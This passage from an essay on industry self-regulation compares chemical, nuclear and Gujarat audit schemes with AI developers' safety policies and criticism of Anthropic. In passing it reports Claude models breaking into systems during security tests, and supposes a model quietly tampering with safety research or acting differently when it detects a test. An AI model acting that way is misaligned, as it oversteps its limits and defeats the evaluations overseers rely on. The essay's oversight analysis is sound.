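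The evidence that membership made companies worse is weaker than the evidence that it did not help. When King and Lenox accounted for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

Their explanation is that membership worked as a "smoke screen". Without the programme, each company would have responded to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could have learned something from the differences. Once all the members had adopted the same codes, they matched in name only, and this protected the careless companies by making them look much like the careful ones.

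*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tries to correct for the fact that companies choose whether to join. It uses the circumstances of a company's other plants. If local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure should not directly change pollution at its plant in Louisiana. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, the paper estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Since pollution was falling by about 4% a year, this would cancel nearly four years of progress.

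The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier version of the work, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and found no average effect on pollution per employee, though several of its calculations showed increases of 7–9% in toxic air pollution. But none of these studies found that members cleaned up faster on average.

Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership improved safety. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys a company's equipment and injures its workers, so the company gains from learning to prevent one even if nobody checks. Much of the harm from pollution, however, falls on other people, as does the harm that AI safeguards mainly protecting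 strangers are meant to prevent.

The programme also helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one company's accident did more harm to other chemical companies after a major crisis, and less after the industry began regulating itself. Members therefore got some of the benefit they wanted without reducing pollution faster than their competitors.

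### What outside certification changed

Criticism from researchers contributed to the reform of Responsible Care. When Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's findings, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King discusses his research, a federal report said his work with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. King and Lenox did not need access to the companies, because the law had already made the emissions data public.

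From 2005, members had to hire accredited auditors to certify their management systems, and all had to complete an audit by the end of 2007. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) compared members with other chemical plants before and after this change. Its preliminary results showed that emissions fell in both groups, with no statistically significant additional fall among members after certification began. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) used data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant average effect on accidents.

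Outside checks may still be useful despite these results, because these auditors did not require any particular level of emissions. They certified only that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, so a company could pass with a well-documented system and modest goals. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a similar weakness, since its regular outside review of procedures does not have to judge whether the company's safety tests are any good.

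Vidovic and colleagues note that the share of Responsible Care's original activities covered by government rules also rose, from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002. By then, members could no longer distinguish themselves by doing most of what the codes required, because the law required their competitors to do it too.

### Nuclear power's confidential inspections

American nuclear power companies set up a stricter system after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Later that year, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Its inspection teams, which include experienced staff from other power companies, visit each plant roughly every two years, watch people work, and grade the plant. INPO gives its findings to the company but does not publish them, partly so that employees will speak frankly.

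Insurers are the first of three groups that make INPO's private grades matter to nuclear operators. Operators buy much of their property insurance from a company they own jointly, which requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. A poor inspection can therefore raise an operator's premiums even if no customer hears of it.

The chief executives of the other operators also apply pressure. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes meetings at which INPO told the assembled executives how each plant had performed. The head of a badly run plant had to face people who understood the criticism and had a strong interest in seeing him fix the problem, because they knew that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them.

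The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can close a plant, stood behind both. King and Lenox quote Rees calling it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. An operator that ignored a confidential warning therefore risked having INPO share it with the commission.

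The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best example of strict checking without public critics. Its inspectors had access and expertise that no journalist could match, and the people who learned the results could punish a bad operator. The key factor in the exposure model is the chance that a lapse has consequences for the company, and INPO's members could face consequences without a newspaper story.

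Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, but researchers can't measure its effect the way King and Lenox measured Responsible Care's. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when nearly every company in an industry joins a programme at once, there are no non-members to compare them with. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which may explain some of the improvement.

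Private inspectors have also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had developed over years while both INPO and the federal regulator were inspecting the plant.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Inspectors need a reason to report what they find, and a large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how to give them one. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules looked strict in other ways. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

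*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system produced largely false information. For particles in smoke, auditors reported that 93% of ordinary plants were within the legal limit. When independent engineers measured the smoke, 59% of the readings were over it. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors had probably not taken all the required measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

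The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of doing the work properly.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

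The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The readings for smoke particles show how large the change was. Under the old system, auditors tended to report figures just below the limit, which made a plant appear compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

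| Readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the independent engineers | 19% | 14% |

Auditors under the new rules still reported too many convenient figures, but far fewer than before.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator used its powers often enough to be credible. About a tenth of the plants that submitted audits had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the study.

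A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the measured reduction. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. But they had reason to think the extreme readings were real, because those plants had records of breaking the rules.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one achieved. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had their own effect. But the researchers thought that the changes reinforced one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business.

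METR takes no fee from Anthropic for its reviews, so this arrangement avoids one of the faults in Gujarat's old system. But Anthropic still chooses METR, and no independent team routinely repeats a random sample of METR's tests. Gujarat's old rules suggest that requiring qualifications and limiting years of service are not enough. A law could require evaluators to be assigned at random from an approved list, and a second team to repeat some of their work without warning. This would be easiest for tests with a clear result, such as how often a model gives dangerous instructions.

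### When companies police themselves

Gujarat's system relied on outsiders to measure each plant's pollution. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied a US Environmental Protection Agency policy that places more trust in companies, reducing penalties for those that find, disclose and correct their own violations. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act to find out when a commitment to self-policing led to better compliance.

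Sites were more likely to follow through on their commitment to regulate themselves when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or had often broken the rules. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on a company's willingness to behave well but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

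One reason surveillance helps while threats do not is that a company facing a specific threat may promise whatever will make it go away. Regular inspections across an industry instead assure a willing company that its competitors can't easily gain by cheating. A safety leader needs this assurance before it slows down. The evidence on surveillance is less conclusive than the evidence from Gujarat, since regulators did not choose at random which sites to watch.

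Anthropic published its safety framework before any government deadline, while Meta and xAI published theirs as a deadline arrived. If AI companies behave like the sites in this study, Anthropic's framework was more likely to be sincere than the other two. But the study also found that willing companies did better under close surveillance, and California's AI law provides little of that.

### The California effect

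Strict safety standards can also spread because a government enforces them in a market too important for companies to give up. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). Federal law allowed California to set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and carmakers met them so they could sell cars in the state. In 1990, Congress tightened the national limits to match California's and let other states adopt the even stricter ones California was planning.

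German carmakers that exported to the United States had already learned to build cleaner cars, so they had less to lose from strict rules at home than competitors that had not. Germany then pushed for tighter limits across Europe. Companies that have already paid to meet a standard may want the law to impose the same cost on their competitors.

California's emissions rules for cars resemble Anthropic's strategy, because in both cases the companies that meet a high standard help raise the standard for everyone. But California set a limit, tested the cars, and could keep those that failed off the market, rather than relying on customers to reward clean cars or on carmakers' descriptions of their own engines.

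California's AI law gives other governments less to copy, because it enforces frameworks that developers write themselves. A common standard for safeguards would give those governments something definite to adopt. A rule about products would still miss some of the danger, because while a car that is never sold does little harm, AI developers can take serious risks with models they use only internally.

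Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers at West Virginia University helped uncover the deception by measuring exhaust on the road, where the cars polluted far more. AI evaluators face a similar problem even if nobody cheats, because a model that can detect a test may behave differently during it.

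### What carries over to AI

AI has few frontier developers, which should make it easier for them to copy the nuclear industry's self-regulation. Their chief executives could meet in one room and hear how each company had performed. The companies also share an interest in preventing a disaster, since one company's failure could bring harsh restrictions on all of them.

But nuclear operators had much less reason to hide things from one another. King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced competition between them. A power company in Ohio lost few customers when one in Pennsylvania became safer or more efficient. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, which is why the embedded-evaluator terms at Anthropic and OpenAI protect trade secrets so carefully. A small industry also has fewer companies that could hold out, but each holdout matters more. The Criminology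 Research Council's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care in Australia, argued that most companies' voluntary compliance may depend on forcing the code on a minority of free riders.

Insurance would also be difficult to copy. Insurers can estimate the cost of a damaged reactor, but they have no record of past losses to help them price an AI catastrophe, and the largest losses could exceed what they could pay. They could still charge developers that refuse inspection more to cover ordinary risks, such as a model breaking into another company's systems.

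AI also changes much faster than these industries did. Responsible Care took about sixteen years to move from its first codes to compulsory certification. INPO could visit a plant every two years because a reactor stays much the same between visits. Anthropic finished training three new models between July and October 2026, so inspections every two years could miss several generations of models. Evaluators who stay inside the company are better suited to this pace, if they can act on their findings before the next model arrives.

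The lack of an agreed measure of safety may be harder to overcome. Researchers could expose Responsible Care because factories had to report their emissions of particular chemicals by weight. Duflo and colleagues could catch false audits because two people measuring the same chimney should get similar results. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. In AI, even METR and Anthropic could not tell from the evidence whether the company's progress had reached the factor of two in its own threshold.

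Without a common measure, the public gets figures that each company or industry has chosen. The American Chemistry Council, the trade association that now runs the programme, reports in *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) a 24% reduction in the most serious class of process accidents and a third year of record-low injury rates among its members' employees. These may be real achievements, but figures for members alone can't show whether members are safer than other companies. Likewise, a safety leader's figures can't show whether it is safer than its competitors if they don't publish comparable ones.

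Even comparable figures would be a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. King and Lenox measured companies' performance by the pollution their factories released every year, because accidents happened too seldom to use. An AI developer could have excellent figures for years while a serious danger went unmeasured.

The chemical and nuclear industries reformed after accidents that nobody could overlook. AI developers have had a smaller warning in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which became public because the victim noticed the break-in. If a model quietly tampered with a company's safety research, there might be no victim outside the company to report it.

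## What happens to the strategy if critics ease off?

Critics and journalists working only from public pages were the first to point out three of the eight lapses in Anthropic's record. No law or contract obliges them to keep looking, and some have already moved on. Amodei says he wants the criticism to continue, and said so most clearly in his October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's answer

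The exchange followed the leak of Anthropic's draft federal AI safety bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, defended the draft on X, and Calvin responded with nine complaints about Anthropic's conduct. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that Calvin also argued that if OpenAI had done the same nine things, Anthropic's own employees would have condemned them as proof of greed.

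Amodei replied within hours. Mowshowitz's summary on thezvi sorts his answers into three groups.

| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A chip-design team, $500 billion in computing deals, Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy spending of computing power on faster AI research | This is ordinary business that predates his call to slow down |
| Version 3 of the RSP, and a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of models | Anthropic needs the flexibility |
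| A letter to Congress about Claude's break-ins, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

Amodei wrote that something would be wrong if a company as large as Anthropic did not get "harshly criticized basically every day", and that the public benefits from having people whose job is to scrutinise AI companies. Any chief executive can say this, but Amodei also gave a detailed answer instead of asking Calvin to stop, so his critics had specific claims to check.

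He then listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost and argued that they far outweighed Calvin's list. He included the biological safeguards, the Mythos delay, and the fact that in June he had called for the government to have the power to block model releases, when that was still an unpopular idea. Mowshowitz, summarizing the list, also mentions Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon and a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund.

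Such a comparison is a sensible way to judge whether Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, but it can't excuse a particular lapse. Strict biological safeguards, for example, don't make Anthropic's letter to Congress any more accurate. The letter attributed the break-ins to a misconfigured test rather than to the models' goals, and Anthropic later walked it back.

Mowshowitz understood Amodei to suggest that the right number of mistakes is not zero. This is reasonable, since a company that never made a mistake in public would probably be saying very little. But the three matters on which Amodei made concessions were all things Anthropic had said or proposed to politicians or the public, so Calvin was able to read them and complain.

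### How scrutiny relaxes

A critic may think that Anthropic has had more than its share of attention. In *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically*, the blogger awestover gives reasons for having eased off: Anthropic has a safety team, a better safety culture, many employees who care about the dangers, and a record of sacrifices that signal it cares too. awestover also advises people who insist on making AI more capable to do it at Anthropic, with Google DeepMind as second choice. These reasons may be good, but an outsider can judge a safety culture only by what the company and its staff reveal.

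Other critics join the company or the organisations that review it. Karnofsky once ran Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. Ryan Greenblatt criticised Anthropic's security rules in 2025, and METR hired him the next year to help investigate the Hugging Face attack. These moves let knowledgeable people see more, and don't always silence them. Cotra, who works at METR, still published her own argument that companies should disclose more. But critics who make such moves take on duties of confidentiality, and their friends outside may hesitate to attack a former colleague's work.

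Donations from Anthropic's shareholders could soften criticism more widely. The company's shares began trading in November 2026, a debut that The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* called record-setting. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* quotes the policy writer Anton Leicht, who predicted that within a year "newly-minted lab millionaires" would look for ways to spend their money on changing policy. He urged the AI safety field to diversify its funding before the money arrived. Many of these donors may sincerely want tough oversight, but a watchdog funded by Anthropic's shareholders has a reason to choose another target even if nobody asks it to.

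The auditing organisation AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using the models of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Miles Brundage of AVERI said that it took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind. Credits from several rivals create less dependence than a grant from one. But AVERI's rule doesn't obviously cover donations from ordinary employees, who may soon have a lot of money to give.

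Outside monitoring projects also end. AI Lab Watch, which rated Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, is no longer maintained. Zach Stein-Perlman launched it in April 2024, and in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* he described it as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". His list of posts shows that within a month he had criticised Google DeepMind's safety framework a day after its release, questioned whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had any power, and argued that AI companies were not really using external evaluators.

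In September 2025, Stein-Perlman announced on the site that he had stopped maintaining it and might return or hand it to someone else. He gave no reason there, so the closure doesn't show that he had come to trust the companies. His newsletter also stopped that month, after twenty issues, according to Reletter's directory entry, *AI Lab Watch*.

In the site's last scores, no company got more than 5% for preparing to protect its models from the most capable thieves, or more than 8% for preparing for models that scheme against their developers. Those scores predate version 3 of the RSP, the Mythos models and the embedded evaluators. When one person decided to stop, a regular comparison of the main developers ended just before a year of large changes. Other outsiders are still active, including The Midas Project, which brought the California complaint against OpenAI in February 2026.

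Finally, the public may assume that official evaluators have taken over the critics' work. METR's team sees far more of Anthropic than any blogger, but most of Calvin's complaints concern business strategy, lobbying and public statements, which reviewers of models and safeguards don't normally judge. Official reviews also need outside readers, such as the journalist who responded to Anthropic's redactions by suggesting that Congress subpoena the company.

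### The inspection game

In an inspection game, the chance q that outsiders expose a lapse depends on whether a critic decides to look. The version here is deliberately simple, and its numbers are invented.

A company decides whether to keep a promise and a critic decides whether to check, each without knowing the other's choice. Checking takes k of the critic's time or money. Exposing a lapse is worth b to the critic, who may care about public safety, professional reputation or both. A check always finds any lapse, and a critic who checks a company that kept its promise loses k.

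Neither the company nor the critic can settle on one choice. If the company always kept its promise, the critic would stop checking, and the company could then break it without being caught. If the company always broke its promise, the critic would always check, and the company would do better to keep it. The game is stable only when each side chooses at random, with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

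If the company lapses with probability λ, a check brings the critic λb on average and costs k. The critic has no preference between checking and not checking when λb = k, so the lapse rate must be

λ = k/b.

If k = 1 and b = 5, the company lapses 20% of the time, and doubling the cost of checking raises that to 40%.

The company's payoffs determine how often the critic checks. As in the exposure model, the company gains nothing by switching when q(r + L) = c. With that model's original numbers (r = 10, L = 5 and c = 3), q is 0.2, so the critic checks 20% of the time.

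| | Lapse rate | Checking rate | Lapses that nobody finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Checking costs half as much | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Checking costs twice as much | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Exposing a lapse is worth half as much to the critic | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Exposure costs the company twice as much | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Making checks easier lowers the company's lapse rate, but a heavier penalty doesn't change it. When exposure does the company more harm, the critic can deter lapses with fewer checks, so it checks half as often and slightly more lapses go unnoticed. The checking rate is also a poor sign of how well scrutiny works, because once both sides have adjusted, making checks harder leads to more lapses but doesn't reduce the number of checks.

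Trust and money affect b, the value to a watchdog of exposing a lapse. Suppose a watchdog would lose a grant worth 2.5 if it exposed Anthropic. The value of exposure then falls from 5 to 2.5, and the lapse rate doubles, just as it does when the cost of checking doubles. If the grant is worth 4.5, exposure is worth only 0.5, less than the cost of a check, so the watchdog never checks and a selfish company always lapses.

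Several of the assumptions are unrealistic, and some of the conclusions depend on them:

- **Checks often miss things.** If a check finds a lapse only half the time, the lapse rate rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If it finds one only a fifth of the time, checking is no longer worth the cost unless the company always lapses. Public critics face these odds when the evidence is in Anthropic's internal records.
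- **Some inspectors check on a fixed schedule.** Heavier penalties then do reduce lapses. If inspectors always check 0.2 of the time, doubling the company's loss from 15 to 30 means that it will keep promises costing up to 6 instead of 3. The engineers in Gujarat rechecked a fixed share of readings in this way.
- **A bigger scandal may reward the critic too.** If b rises along with the company's loss, a heavier penalty lowers the lapse rate.
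- **Critics can leave the work to one another.** If all of them benefit equally whoever exposes the lapse, the lapse rate in the starting case rises from 0.2 towards 0.25 as their number grows.
- **Companies may be conscientious or careless.** A company that values its promise more than the promise costs won't choose to lapse at all. Many real lapses, including the break-ins during security tests, are accidents, and outside checks help mainly by finding them.

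The model therefore can't predict how often Anthropic lapses, but it does draw attention to how much work checking takes, and much of that is up to Anthropic. The August risk report ran to 186 pages, and the RSP has gone through many versions. A complete changelog lets a critic find a weakened rule in minutes. Greenblatt, in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, objected to the narrower security standard nine days after Anthropic introduced it. When Anthropic removed its promise to prepare for a pause without listing the change, critics took about a year to point it out.

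### From an unseen lapse to a lower standard

If critics ease off, Anthropic's standard could drift, even if it doesn't collapse. Each revision of a policy looks modest compared with the previous version, and few people inside a fast-growing company will remember the original. Outsiders who keep the old versions partly make up for that.

Competitors that follow Anthropic will then match whatever its standard has become. One that copies a test Anthropic has weakened can honestly say it follows the leader's practice. A company that wants to do less can also invoke the clauses about competitors' weaker safeguards.

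Legislators can make the lower standard permanent, and one law often borrows from another. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft federal bill uses language from California's AI laws. Borrowing saves work and keeps rules consistent, but it can also spread a weak clause to several laws before anyone has tested it. A legislature takes much longer to amend a law than Anthropic takes to amend a policy.

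A lapse discovered late damages trust more than one that critics catch early. A customer who is 80% sure that Anthropic is careful might hear of a small lapse that lasted a month. Perhaps 40% of careful companies and 60% of careless ones would have such a lapse, so the customer's confidence should fall only to about 73%. If the company had instead hidden a serious lapse for three years, which perhaps 5% of careful companies and 50% of careless ones would do, confidence should fall to about 29%. The customer would also have reason to doubt the company's other safety claims, including the true ones.

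The damage would probably spread beyond Anthropic. Chemical companies suffered from one another's accidents. Similarly, people who had trusted the most safety-minded AI developer might conclude that safety promises in general are advertising. Honest competitors would then benefit less from their own precautions. Politicians who oppose regulation could also cite the case, although it would be an argument for inspection.

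Nobody has seen this whole sequence happen in AI, but parts of it have occurred. Critics say that Anthropic dropped its promise about the fourth safety level months before it announced the change, and smaller companies have published policies with wording close to Anthropic's.

### The case for easing off

One argument for easing off is that criticism can discourage disclosure, because a company that publishes hundreds of pages gives its critics more to search for faults. Suppose two companies each have ten lapses in a year, and one discloses eight while the other discloses one. If critics only react to what they read, the more open company receives eight times as much criticism for the same conduct.

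If audiences punish companies for what they publish and forget what they withhold, the "full disclosure" process that David Autor described runs backwards. The most open company will learn to publish less, and its competitors will notice and never start publishing.

Criticism can also weaken a company that critics should want to have influence. A recruit or customer who rejects Anthropic because of its failings may choose a competitor with worse ones. If safety-minded people withhold their approval no matter how much Anthropic does, it gains nothing for its safety practices from the people who should value them most.

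Critics have limited time, and one careless developer can harm everyone, so an hour spent on a company that publishes no risk report may do more good than another hour on Anthropic's report. The leaders of a large company also make many decisions at once, and an outsider can easily mistake their confusion for bad faith. If critics treat every error as a betrayal, the company may stop listening to them, even when they are right.

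The reaction to the draft bill supports some of this. Drafting a bill exposed Anthropic to criticism that a developer without one would avoid. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, on thezvi, criticised the bill before Mowshowitz had time to read it in full, though he relied on others who had. He quoted one critic who called it "astonishingly bad" and another, Charlie Bullock, who found it weaker than a rival bill in some important respects but wrote that Anthropic deserved some credit because other frontier developers had not proposed as much.

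These are good arguments for criticising differently, but most don't require criticising less. Critics can count silence against a company, as the studies of safety frameworks and White House commitments did by giving zeros for missing evidence. They can also treat a lapse that a company reports promptly as less serious than one it hides. AI Lab Watch compared companies using one set of criteria, so a secretive company gained nothing by saying little. Its closure removed a kind of scrutiny that did not punish openness. Essays about a single company, which are more likely to punish openness, continued.

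Calvin's test of consistency also helps here if critics apply it to praise as well as blame. Someone who would welcome a flawed 186-page risk report from xAI should give Anthropic some credit for publishing one. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation came close to this balance on the draft bill. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) reports that the group praised the access the bill would give evaluators but objected that developers could still write and loosen their own safety criteria.

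Critics' limited time can also be a reason to watch Anthropic. If two competitors copy each of Anthropic's practices, a weak practice at Anthropic affects three companies. Anyone who believes in the race to the top should therefore want Anthropic to get especially close scrutiny. Someone who doubts that competitors copy Anthropic at all has more reason to watch other companies instead.

### What criticism has changed

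Anthropic sometimes changes its plans when critics object. On 18 October, within days of the leak, Cimino wrote that the company would revise the part of its draft bill that would override state laws, to make clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate whether a developer is able to shut down a model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz called this an improvement but still unacceptable, because in his view Cimino had addressed details and missed the central objection. In early November, Baker Botts still described the bill as overriding some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though the firm may have been working from the leaked draft.

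Other cases are less clear. Anthropic gave up its restrictive severance terms after Habryka revealed them, though by its own account it had already begun to. It did not restore its earlier security standard after Greenblatt and others complained, and it kept version 3 of the RSP in force despite objections. In these cases, critics had more success changing particular wording than securing anything that would have slowed Anthropic down.

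Critics may still achieve more at Anthropic than elsewhere, because they have more influence on a company whose staff read the criticism and care whether it is true. When Stein-Perlman called xAI's new safety framework "dreadful" in 2025, the company had not replied a week later. Mowshowitz hurried to publish his first post on the leaked bill partly so that Anthropic's employees could look into it and ask questions.

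It is harder to tell whether criticism has made Anthropic more secretive. The company publishes much more about its risks than it did in 2023 and has let METR's team in, which is evidence against this. But new laws also require some disclosure, and Anthropic might have published even more if its critics had been gentler. Its July 2026 limit on how many employees are guaranteed full risk reports does suggest secrecy, but Anthropic did not give criticism as a reason.

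The best evidence for the worry comes from official reviews, where fear of criticism affected what outsiders could see or say in two cases. One reason Karnofsky gave for the RSP's late trigger was that it is hard to answer an unfair reviewer without revealing secrets. The risk of deterring future invitations also shaped METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face attack.

This concern applies less to critics who work from public documents. Anthropic can answer them without revealing secrets, as Amodei did when he replied to Calvin, and it can't exclude them by not inviting them.
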